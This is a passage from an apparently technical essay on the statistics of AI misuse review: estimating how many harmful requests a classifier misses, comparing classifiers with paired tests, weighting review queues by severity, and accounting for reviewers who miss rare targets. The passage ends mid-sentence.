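If the provider knows the model's error rates, it can correct the total without knowing which hits are false. Let r be the model's capture rate and f its false positive rate. As before, the share flagged is r × true share + f × (1 − true share), and solving for the true share gives

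true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models.

If the model catches 90% of harmful requests and f is 0.1%, it flags about 1,005 requests in the lower band, and the formula correctly gives 17 harmful ones. But if the provider believes f is 0.09%, the formula gives 127, and if it believes f is 0.11%, the formula gives −93. Measuring f to within a tenth of its value would take human labels on about 384,000 harmless requests, more than twice the 175,000 labels the model was supposed to save.

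Those labels would also have to come from the lower band itself, because false positive rates differ between kinds of traffic. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about models used as judges. Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model to label Pinterest's samples, therefore estimate its error rates on a random part of the same sample.

The correction works better when the thing to be counted is common. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a small language model to look for signs of four kinds of vulnerability in almost 3,000 incident logs from a UK police force. The model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. People then checked 250 passages, and a simulation applied the pattern of their corrections to the whole set, which lowered the estimate to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to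 6.5%). The estimate for homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%, partly because the model had treated people staying in hotels or hospitals as homeless.

In that study, 250 labels were enough to correct a large overcount because the model's flags were common and many of them were wrong. The labels were less useful for finding misses. Reviewers found no missed signs of substance misuse in the 166 passages that the model had marked as free of them. The simulation redraws its corrections from these same labels, so it can never produce a miss, and its interval leaves out the uncertainty about misses. The reviewers had not picked the 166 passages at random. Even if they had, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.8% on the share of such passages with missed signs. In the lower band of the running example, 1.8% would be almost 18,000 requests.

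The formula gives no estimate for a system that flags nothing, because r and f are then both zero and it divides zero by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case in *Catching One in Five*, from an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which people confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model had often noted such problems, but the developers hadn't connected its quality scores to the check.

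Adding up a model's probabilities has the same problem as counting its verdicts. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested a model that answers set questions about police reports of road crashes and gives each answer a probability. The probabilities ranked reports well but overstated how common events were until Rafe and Das recalibrated them on human labels. The model also rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, which is too coarse for events rarer than its lowest value. If a model gave every request in the lower band a probability of 0.01, the probabilities would add up to 9,900 harmful requests.

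A better use of the model is to choose requests for people to read. Staff could read all 1,005 flagged requests in about two days and would find 15 of the 17 harmful requests, without needing to know f. The provider would still not know how many the model had missed. If the model missed the same requests as the classifier, staff might find very few harmful requests and wrongly conclude that few existed.

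### Seeded requests and outside reports

Seeding estimates the capture rate without labelling unread traffic. It scores known harmful requests, as in the previous section's test for cascades. If 98 of 200 seeds score high enough to enter the day's top 500, the estimated capture rate is 49%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Dividing the 49 harmful requests that reviewers found in live traffic by 0.49 gives an estimated total of 100.

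This works only if the classifier catches the seeds as often as it catches real harmful requests. If the provider copies its seeds from past catches, the classifier might catch 90% of them, which would imply a total of only 54. If red-teamers write the seeds to evade detection, it might catch 30%, which would imply 163. OpenAI similarly cautions that the error rates from its tests of how ChatGPT responds to users in distress don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. Seeds are therefore more useful for checking whether the classifier still catches a known kind of attack than for counting misses.

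The provider can also use seeds to measure reviewers' mistakes by adding a few to the queue without telling the reviewers. Grossman and Cormack stress that recall should cover the whole process, including human review. If reviewers recognized only 90% of the harmful requests they read, the provider's count of 49 would fall to about 44.

Reports from outsiders such as victims, police or researchers can reveal real misses that no one thought to seed. But Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported and some users don't report content they were looking for. Reports are likely to be even scarcer for private conversations with an AI model, because the person who made a harmful request has little reason to report it and usually no one else has seen it.

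Reported requests may also be unrepresentative of all harmful requests. If reviewers catch a plan early and the provider bans the user, there may be no victim to report it. Misses would then be overrepresented among reported cases, and a capture rate based on those cases would be too low. If reviewers never saw ten of the reported requests, they missed at least ten, but the reports don't show how many more they missed.

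### A second detector

Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. If the first list has n₁ cases, the second has n₂ and m are on both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

To use it, the provider runs a second detector on the same traffic and has staff review that detector's top 500 as well. Suppose each detector finds 49 of the 100 harmful requests. If the detectors are independent, the second should find 49% of the requests the first found, or about 24. The estimated total is 49 × 49 / 24, or about 100. The table uses the bell-curve model from earlier sections to show what happens when the detectors' scores for harmful requests are correlated.

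| Correlation | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 74 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 66 | 75 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 39 | 59 | 62 | 79% |
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 100% |

The more alike the two detectors are, the better the first one appears to be. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which uses capture-recapture to count infections, assumes that the lists are independent and that every case has an equal chance of appearing on each list. Harmful requests are likely to violate both assumptions. Suppose that 50 of 100 harmful requests are blatant, and that each detector finds 90% of those but only 8% of the subtle ones. Even if the detectors err independently within each group, they share about 41 finds, and the estimated total is 59 instead of 100.

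A second language model may share the first one's mistakes, as in a cascade. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected.

An experiment on AI agents' logs shows how much the choice of lists matters. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed agents' recorded actions while repeatedly shutting down the components that delivered two of the logs. When those logs were compared with a separate record of what the agents had changed by the end, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or in 269 of 300 if 23 runs excluded for technical faults count as failures. The interval estimated from the two logs alone, which lost records in the same outages,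 contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

Such a failure may not be visible in the result. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number in only 18.7% of trials, but it was barely wider than before.

A random sample can serve as the second list, which guarantees that the two lists are independent. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) proposes this for disease surveillance, where doctors mostly test people at high risk. But a random sample of 10,000 requests from all the traffic in the running example contains only one harmful request on average, so the provider again finds too few.

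False alarms can instead make the count too high. In ecology, genotyping errors create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that these ghosts inflate the estimated population. A harmless request that only one detector lists as a find would have the same effect, so staff need to confirm every find.

The confirmed finds are useful even if the detectors aren't independent. With a correlation of 0.5, staff find 66 different harmful requests across the two lists, so the first detector's capture rate is at most 49/66, or 74%. The provider can choose between the detectors by comparing only how many harmful requests each one finds, since the unknown total is the same for both.

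## How many harmful cases are needed to tell two classifiers apart?

Suppose a provider runs two classifiers on the same day's traffic, which contains 100 harmful requests. Reviewers find 49 of them in the first classifier's top 500 and 59 in the second's. The second did better that day, but the order might be reversed on another. Chance would affect both counts even if the provider knew the label of every request and so avoided the problem of unknown totals.

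### Why more traffic hardly helps

The AUC is the average, over harmful requests, of the share of harmless requests that each one outscores. With almost a million harmless requests, each share is nearly exact, but there are only 100 of them to average. The variance of the estimate is approximately

variance of AUC = v / P + w / (N − P)

where v measures how much the shares vary between harmful requests. The second term is the matching quantity for harmless requests, and its denominator is so large that it almost vanishes.

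For the middle one of the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99, v and w are both about 0.0012 under the bell-curve model. This gives a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of 0.0035. The standard error would still be 0.0035 if the provider kept only 10,000 of the harmless requests, but four times as many harmful requests would halve it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's working paper likewise says that, for credit ratings, the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of defaulters in the sample.

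### 825 defaults or ten

Engelmann and colleagues measured this on the German central bank's data. They built three models of default from four accounting figures each, using balance sheets from 1987 to 1993, and tested them on about 200,000 balance sheets from the following six years, with about 825 defaults. They then drew four samples of 500 companies with 100, 50, 20 and 10 defaults. These are the results for their first model:

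| Defaults | AUC | Standard error | 95% interval, normal approximation | 95% interval, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 825 | 0.812 | 0.006 | 0.800 to 0.824 | 0.800 to 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.838 | 0.020 | 0.798 to 0.877 | 0.798 to 0.875 |
| 50 | 0.813 | 0.023 | 0.769 to 0.858 | 0.766 to 0.856 |
| 20 | 0.859 | 0.038 | 0.786 to 0.933 | 0.780 to 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.062 | 0.751 to 0.994 | 0.738 to 0.967 |

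The last four samples are the same size, yet the standard error of the AUC triples as the number of defaults falls from 100 to 10. The accuracy ratio is 2AUC − 1, so its standard error is twice that of the AUC. With ten defaults, the interval for the accuracy ratio runs from 0.50 to 0.99, so the model could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect.

The normal approximation takes the estimated AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The bootstrap simulates new samples by drawing defaulters at random from those in the data, putting each one back before the next draw, and doing the same for the other companies. It calculates the AUC for each of thousands of simulated samples and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. With 50 or more defaults, the two methods agreed almost perfectly. With 20 or 10, the bootstrap intervals were lopsided because the AUC cannot exceed 1,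 but the normal approximation was still close. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the normal approximation was adequate for practically any rating system, though they also advised having at least 50 defaults.

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* repeated the exercise with simulated scores, for which the true AUC was known. With 15 or fewer defaults, the intervals contained the true value too rarely. With fewer than 20, the normal approximation did better than the bootstrap, whose intervals were too narrow. One reason is that a very small sample has few distinct resamples. Five defaulters, for example, can produce only 126.

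Engelmann and colleagues also compared the models with each other. The first and third differed in only one accounting figure, and their AUCs on the full data were 0.812 and 0.808. That gap is smaller than either standard error, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. But the test of the difference gave p = 0.0007, meaning that if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only 7 times in 10,000. The test could detect such a small gap because the models ranked companies so similarly that the errors in their AUCs had a correlation of 0.98. A sample that raised one AUC usually raised the other by nearly the same amount, so the difference varied much less between samples than either AUC did.

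In the sample with 100 defaults, the same comparison gave p = 0.86, and the third model was very slightly ahead. Even the first and second models, whose AUCs differed by 0.033 on the full data, were no longer distinguishable (p = 0.24). The running example has 100 harmful requests a day, so a provider comparing classifiers on one day's traffic would have roughly the same difficulty telling them apart.

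### An interval for the capture rate

If a classifier captures 49 of 100 harmful requests, the standard error of its capture rate is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 49% plus or minus 10 points, the same margin of error as in an opinion poll with 100 respondents.

The Wilson interval is a better choice because it also works near 0% and 100%. With z = 1.96,

centre = (h + z²/2) / (P + z²)

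half-width = z / (P + z²) × √(h(P − h)/P + z²/4)

For h = 49 and P = 100, the Wilson interval has a centre of 49.0% and a half-width of 9.6 points, so it runs from 39.4% to 58.7%. The simple method gives nearly the same result, 39.2% to 58.8%. But if the provider measures the capture rate for weapons requests alone, and the classifier found 9 out of 10, the simple interval runs from 71% to an impossible 109%, while the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. Since z² is about 4, the Wilson centre is close to the capture rate we would get by adding two imaginary finds and two misses.

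*SITO* uses Wilson intervals for this reason. Its results also show that a few cases are enough to detect a large difference. The service caught 95.1% of 814 messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of 107 reports by third parties. The interval for third-party reports is wide, from 54.1% to 72.1%, but it lies far below the interval for perpetrators' messages.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) reports that the Wilson interval can be slightly too narrow for very small probabilities, such as the false positive rate at the review budget. The exact interval is wider, but it contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. If 10 of 23,000 harmless test requests score above a threshold, the exact interval runs from about 210 to 800 false alarms a day in the running example.

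The capture rate's standard error is 5 points, about 14 times the AUC's 0.35 points. The AUC's error is smaller because each harmful request contributes the share of harmless requests ranked below it, which is usually close to 1, whereas it counts as either 0 or 1 toward the capture rate. The smaller error doesn't make the AUC a better guide to how many harmful requests reviewers will find in 500 reviews.

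A capture rate near 100% takes fewer cases to measure to the same precision than one near 50%. In an example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, measuring a 90% rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 ill patients, compared with about 385 for a 50% rate.

### When the threshold is also an estimate

The interval of plus or minus 10 points assumes the threshold is in the right place. If the provider sets it from a test set, a few high-scoring harmless requests determine where it falls. The effect appears in *pROC* (2011), where Robin, Turck and colleagues demonstrate their software on data from 141 patients with bleeding in the brain. The interval for the capture rate ran from 26.0% to 54.0% at a fixed threshold, and from 32.8% to 68.8% at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, for which the threshold had to be estimated.

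A result by Hsieh and Turnbull, which *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* uses, splits this error into two parts. With R for the capture rate, f for the false positive rate and M for the number of harmless requests in the test set,

variance of capture = R(1 − R)/P + slope² × f(1 − f)/M

The slope of the ROC curve at f is about 247 for the middle classifier at 500 reviews, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate shifts the capture rate by 2.5 points. The table assumes 100 harmful requests.

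| Harmless requests in the test | Expected above the threshold | Error from the harmful sample | Error from the threshold | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 1 | 5.0 points | 10.9 points | ±24 points |
| 23,000 | 10 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | ±12 points |
| 230,000 | 104 | 5.0 points | 1.1 points | ±10 points |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the formula treats the curve as straight near the threshold. Adding harmful requests reduces only the first kind of error. With 1,000 harmful requests and 23,000 harmless ones, the threshold would cause most of the remaining uncertainty.

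This problem nearly disappears when the provider ranks a whole day's traffic and reads the top 500. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* (Ash and Hughes-Oliver, 2022) uses a formula by Jiang and Zhao for this case. The correction depends mainly on the share of positives among cases right at the cutoff. In the running example, that share is about 2.4%, and the correction lowers the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

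A plot can hide this uncertainty. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* points out that a confidence band around a steep curve looks very narrow, even though it may span a large vertical range. A capture-rate curve is steepest at its left end, so the provider should report the interval at 500 reviews as a number.

### Both classifiers on the same requests

The provider can compare two classifiers much more precisely by running both on the same traffic. Suppose the 49 and 59 finds overlap like this:

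| | Second classifier finds it | Second classifier misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier finds it | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| First classifier misses it | 19 | 32 | 51 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

The 72 requests on which the classifiers agree don't help to separate them. If the classifiers were equally good, the other 28 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split of 19 to 9 is from even:

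z = (19 − 9) / √(19 + 9) = 1.89

This gives p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. If the same capture rates had come from two separate sets of 100 harmful requests, p would have been 0.15.

An exact version of the test gives p = 0.09 for the same table, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that this version needs considerably more cases to detect a real difference. The simple version and a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives p = 0.06 here, both did better. *SITO* used the exact version to compare how a service handled 238 messages in English and in Ukrainian translation. Only 11 pairs affected the test, 4 that the service got right only in English and 7 that it got right only in Ukrainian, and p was 0.55.

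The formula for z does not use the 32 harmful requests that neither classifier found. Staff can therefore run the test by reading both top-500 lists and counting the harmful requests that appear on only one, without labelling any other traffic. They do need P to express the difference in percentage points. With P = 100, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 20, using an adjustment by Bonett and Price that Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend.

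To plan a test, let d be the share of harmful requests that only one classifier finds and δ the difference in capture rates. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a trial of dental scanners, gives the standard formula:

harmful requests needed = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With d = 0.28 and δ = 0.10, the formula gives 218 harmful requests, which is a little over two days of traffic in the running example. Without pairing, the provider would need two separate sets of about 390 harmful requests each.

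| Found by only one classifier | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 28% | 877 | 218 | 53 |
| 50% | 1,568 | 391 | 96 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. For the same difference, telling similar classifiers apart takes fewer cases than telling dissimilar ones apart, because fewer of their disagreements cancel out. The provider won't know d in advance, but can estimate it from the first day's data and recalculate the number of cases. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* develops a method for doing this partway through a medical study.

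Ash and Hughes-Oliver propose a test that, unlike McNemar's, accounts for the cutoffs being estimates. They tried both tests on the data with 85 active compounds from the section on review budgets. After 32 compounds, one scoring program had found 9.4% more of the active ones than another. McNemar's test gave p = 0.13 and the new test gave p = 0.03, which rose to 0.06 after they corrected for making nine such comparisons. In the running example, the new test would help little because so few requests near the cutoff are harmful. It should help more on a day when a campaign fills the top of the list with harmful requests.

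With a p-value of 0.06, the second classifier is still the better choice if the two cost the same to run and neither is in use yet. The provider needs stronger evidence if switching is expensive or if it intends to publish a claim of improvement.

### Many requests from one account

These calculations all treat each harmful request as independent evidence. The dental protocol needs 149 tooth surfaces but only 80 patients, and two surfaces in the same mouth may be hard to examine for the same reason. Similarly, a recession pushes many borrowers into default together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's working paper warns that tests that assume independence are likely to be biased when applied to credit portfolios.

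Someone seeking help with an attack may send the same request many times with small changes, and a classifier that misses the first version will probably miss most of the others. If each account sends m harmful requests, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results within an account, then

effective number of cases = P / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 100 harmful requests come from 20 accounts with five each, and ρ is 0.5, they give only as much information as 33 independent requests. The margin of error for a capture rate of 49% grows from 10 percentage points to 17. The paired test that needed 218 harmful requests would need about 650 if its results were clustered to the same degree.

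The capture rate is even less certain when some accounts send many more harmful requests than others. Suppose one account sends 40 of the 100 harmful requests, and the classifier catches all 40. Another 60 accounts send one each, and the classifier catches 9 of those. The capture rate is 49%, but it would be 15% without the large account.

Requests from the same account are not independent, so the provider can calculate the interval with a bootstrap that draws accounts instead of requests. It picks 61 accounts at random with replacement, keeps all the requests from each account it picks, and calculates the capture rate. It repeats this a few thousand times. The large account is absent from more than a third of these samples and appears at least twice in about a quarter. The resulting 95% interval runs from about 8% to 74%, compared with 39% to 59% if the provider wrongly treats the requests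 as independent.

The same method can compare two classifiers, as long as both results for each request are kept together. Suppose 12 of the 19 harmful requests that only the second classifier found came from one account, and the other requests on which the classifiers disagreed each came from a separate account. The second classifier is then ahead in 8 accounts and the first in 9, so the whole ten-point lead comes from one persistent user.

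Resampling can't make up for having too few accounts, just as it couldn't for too few defaults. Collecting more days of traffic helps only if it brings in new accounts. If the same 20 people keep sending similar requests for a week, the provider will have 700 harmful requests but little more evidence about how the classifier would do on other people's requests.

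## When is the highest score the wrong request to review first?

A capture-rate curve gives every harmful request equal weight, whether it concerns a petty scam or a nerve agent. Anyone who uses the curve to plan reviews also assumes that each request needs its own review, that reviewers recognize harm when they read it, and that future traffic will resemble the traffic used to build the curve. When any of these assumptions fails, reading the highest scores first may not prevent the most harm.

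### Severity

Suppose 99 of the day's 100 harmful requests are ordinary fraud and one seeks help with a weapon. The scores are calibrated probabilities, so about 3% of the requests that score 3% are harmful. The top 500 contain 60 fraud requests, only three of them in the last 100 places. Below the top 500 are 100 requests that each have a 1% chance of being the weapons request. Reviewers use their last 100 reviews to find three fraud requests and miss the weapons request.

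The provider could instead rank requests by probability times severity. If it counts a weapons request as 200 times as bad as a fraud request, a 1% chance of one is worth 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is more than a certain case of fraud. The 100 possible weapons requests then move to the top and push the last 100 requests out of the queue. To measure the gain, the provider can plot captured harm instead of the capture rate:

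captured harm = severity of the harmful requests reviewed / severity of all harmful requests

The denominator here is 99 + 200 = 299.

| Order of review | Fraud found | Weapons requests found | Capture rate | Captured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60 of 99 | 0 of 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Probability × severity | 57 of 99 | 1 of 1 | 58% | 86% |

The new order gives up three fraud requests for one weapons request, so it is better at any weight above 3, even if people disagree about the weight of 200. The size of the gain depends on the weight. At a weight of 10, the new order captures 61% of the harm, compared with 55% for the old order.

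Captured harm is also much noisier than the capture rate. The weapons request carries two thirds of the day's total weight, so captured harm depends mostly on whether reviewers see it. A standard formula for the effective number of cases, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 299² / (99 + 200²), or about 2.2. A provider should therefore report the capture rate for each kind of harm next to the weighted figure.

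Banks can weight fraud by the amount at stake because they know it before review. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, tested this on real online card payments, about 3.5% of which were fraudulent. With a budget to review 1% of transactions, ranking by score alone caught 18.8% of the stolen money, and ranking by score times amount caught 38.4%. However, the share of flagged money that was fraudulent fell from 89% to 33%, because multiplying by amount also moved large honest payments up the list. Multiplying by the square root of the amount was a reasonable compromise and caught 33.5% of the stolen money. Training the model to give more weight to large frauds helped less, catching 24.2% at best.

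Social media companies estimate severity and reach instead. Meta says it decides what its staff review first by how much harm a post could lead to, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure used at Meta that multiplies severity by predicted future views plus a constant. Past views don't count because a review can't undo them. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) ranks posts by the probability of a violation times the predicted remaining views. A private request to an AI model has no audience, but the provider could ask how much harm a review can still prevent.

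Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, include this in a formula for checking AI answers:

review value = probability of error × fixability × severity / cost of review

A test of this idea used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by probability alone and ranking by estimated review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the first queue held about 43 errors that reviewers could correct from the available evidence, and the second held about 102. The severity of the errors left unreviewed was higher with the second queue, however, because some of the worst errors were hard to fix. That result is a reason for caution in misuse review, because a weapons request that is hard to resolve may need a specialist rather than a lower place in the queue.

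Dividing each request's value by its review time matters when some reviews take a minute and others an hour. The budget is then a number of hours, and reviewing requests in order of value per hour, highest first, is a good rule of thumb, though it doesn't always give the best possible selection.

### One list or several queues

A ranking can also neglect a whole group of requests because harm is rarer in that group. McDermott and colleagues prove this in their third theorem. Suppose requests come from two groups, and the scores are calibrated in the group with the lower base rate. Among all swaps of two neighbouring requests, one would raise the precision-recall area most. As the lower base rate approaches zero, the probability that both requests in this swap belong to the other group approaches 100%. This happens because calibrated scores are rarely high in a group where harm is rare, so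 the top of the list consists almost entirely of requests from the other group.

They also simulated a developer who repeatedly tries 15 small random changes to a ranking and keeps the best. The base rates were 5% in one group and 1% in the other. Choosing by the AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by the precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew with the difference in base rates.

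The same mechanism probably applies to the capture rate at 500 reviews, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Only swaps across rank 500 change this rate, and few of those swaps involve a group with very few requests near that rank. A developer who tunes a classifier for total capture would therefore work mostly on fraud. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC when several groups must share a scarce resource fairly. For a review team with a fixed budget, the capture rate within each group is a better check.

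The provider could also give each group its own queue. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator for content moderation, sorts queues into segments by features such as severity and content type. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a segment, then a queue, then a job. Separate queues let a company match jobs to reviewers who know the language and set shorter deadlines for urgent reports.

In theory, a single list ranked by expected harm is at least as good as any set of quotas, because each review goes to the request where it is expected to prevent the most harm. Suppose the provider reserves 100 reviews a day for possible weapons requests, and only 20 arrive one day. Reviewers would spend the other 80 reviews on requests with almost no chance of being harmful, when they could have used them to find two or three cases of fraud.

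But the single list needs accurate probabilities and agreed weights. If the provider gave weapons requests a weight of 10 and the classifier scored them at 0.1% instead of the true 1%, their expected harm would appear to be 0.01. The last fraud requests in the queue have an expected harm of 0.03, so reviewers would read none of the weapons requests. A separate weapons queue would be unaffected because it uses only the order within that group. Scores that are too high can also cause errors. At a weight of 200, a wave of 2,000 chemistry questions wrongly scored at 1% would displace all the fraud requests.

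A provider with uncertain scores should reserve some reviews for its most serious categories, because protection against such errors is worth missing two or three fraud cases. It can use any reserved reviews left over on the general list.

### Requests, conversations and accounts

If one account sends ten similar requests and all ten reach the top 500, a reviewer may need to read only one before banning the account. The other nine reviews add to the capture rate but don't change the outcome. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that automation helps the company act on identical reports together so that staff don't read the same thing repeatedly.

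Ranking accounts instead of requests avoids this waste, but an account takes longer to review. Suppose the 100 harmful requests come from 20 accounts with five each, and the 60 that rank in the top 500 come from 12 of those accounts. If an account takes five times as long to review as a request, staff who can review 500 requests a day can review 100 accounts. Ranking accounts is then better only if the top 100 accounts include more than 12 of the 20 harmful ones.

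The provider also has to combine many request scores into one account score. Taking the highest score penalizes heavy users. At the running example's false positive rate of 0.044%, someone who sends 10 harmless requests has a 0.4% chance that at least one reaches the queue, but someone who sends 1,000 has a 36% chance, if the errors are independent. Taking the average avoids this, but reviewers can then miss one serious request from an account that also sent hundreds of requests for recipes.

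The better choice depends on the harm. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* recommends that moderators judge users by their predominant behaviour rather than ban them for one tasteless comment. That is sensible for rudeness, which does most damage when it is persistent, but a single detailed request for help with a pathogen deserves a review whatever else the user has asked.

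Some harm is visible only across several requests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a request looks ordinary unless it is read alongside subtle signs of harmful intent in an earlier conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short factual notes about these signs, called safety summaries, which are kept for a limited time and used only when relevant to a serious concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

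These figures measure how ChatGPT answered, so they don't show how many more cases a review team would find, but they suggest that the wider context contains useful information. Testers who label each request on its own may mark every step of such a case as harmless. The case then doesn't count toward P, and a classifier could have a capture rate of 100% while missing it completely. OpenAI's summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others so far, though OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

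A provider could rank conversations by default and group the ones from the same account, since a conversation gives reviewers some context and takes a moderate amount of time to review. Ranking single requests is still useful for urgent cases, and ranking whole accounts is useful for patterns that build up over weeks.

### Reviewers who miss what they read

A harmful request in the top 500 helps only if the reviewer recognizes it. The share of harm that reviewers actually find is therefore

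found = capture rate × reviewer sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that reviewers recognize among those they read.

People's sensitivity tends to fall when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first examined this in 2005 in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. They found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

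Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in breast cancer specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The two settings differed in more than the base rate, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

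At these miss rates, reviewers who read 60 harmful requests would recognize 42 or 53 of them. The relevant base rate is the queue's, which is 12% in the running example rather than 0.01%. A good classifier may therefore make reviewers more accurate as well as give them more harmful requests to find.

A longer queue can lead reviewers to find fewer harmful requests. With the three-grade classifier, going from 500 to 2,000 reviews on an ordinary day adds almost no harmful requests to the queue, but it lowers their share from 12% to 3%. If reviewers' sensitivity fell from 85% to 80% as a result, they would find 48 harmful requests instead of 51, despite doing four times as many reviews.

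Reviewers may also miss a harmful request because its kind is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. One weapons request in a queue of 500 is 0.2% of the queue. If reviewers recognized 92% of fraud requests and 27% of weapons requests, the share of harm found in the earlier example would average 36% rather than 86%. In a separate queue of 100 possible weapons requests, the same request would make up 1%, and reviewers would know what to look for.

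When a target becomes rare, people can become more or less willing to report it, depending on whether they get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge whether coloured dots were blue, then cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who learned after each answer whether they were right began to call fewer ambiguous dots blue, while those who got no feedback began to call more of them blue. People's ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, so only their standard for calling a dot blue had shifted.

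Reviewers of AI requests may face either pressure. If they rarely learn whether they were right, their idea of harm may widen as real harm becomes rarer, which would keep the provider's count of harmful requests high. If the only feedback comes from wrongly banned users who appeal, reviewers may become too reluctant to flag requests, since nobody appeals when a harmful request is missed. Feedback should therefore include both wrongly flagged requests and missed ones.

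Most attempts to correct the effect have done little. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

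Those experiments used images, and reading text may be different. The closest evidence comes from people who oversee AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who had just seen an agent fail visibly fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people more attentive only briefly. The provider can use occasional known cases in the queue to measure reviewers' sensitivity, but such cases may have to appear often to improve it.

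### Reviewing automatic decisions

Reading the highest scores first makes sense when nothing happens to a request until a person acts. Some review teams instead correct decisions a system has already made. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, consider a classifier that rejects cases below a lower threshold, accepts cases above an upper one and sends the rest to people.

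Let p be the calibrated probability that a case is positive. If the system always makes the more likely decision, it is wrong with probability p when p is below 0.5, and 1 − p when p is above it. A perfect reviewer would remove that error, so

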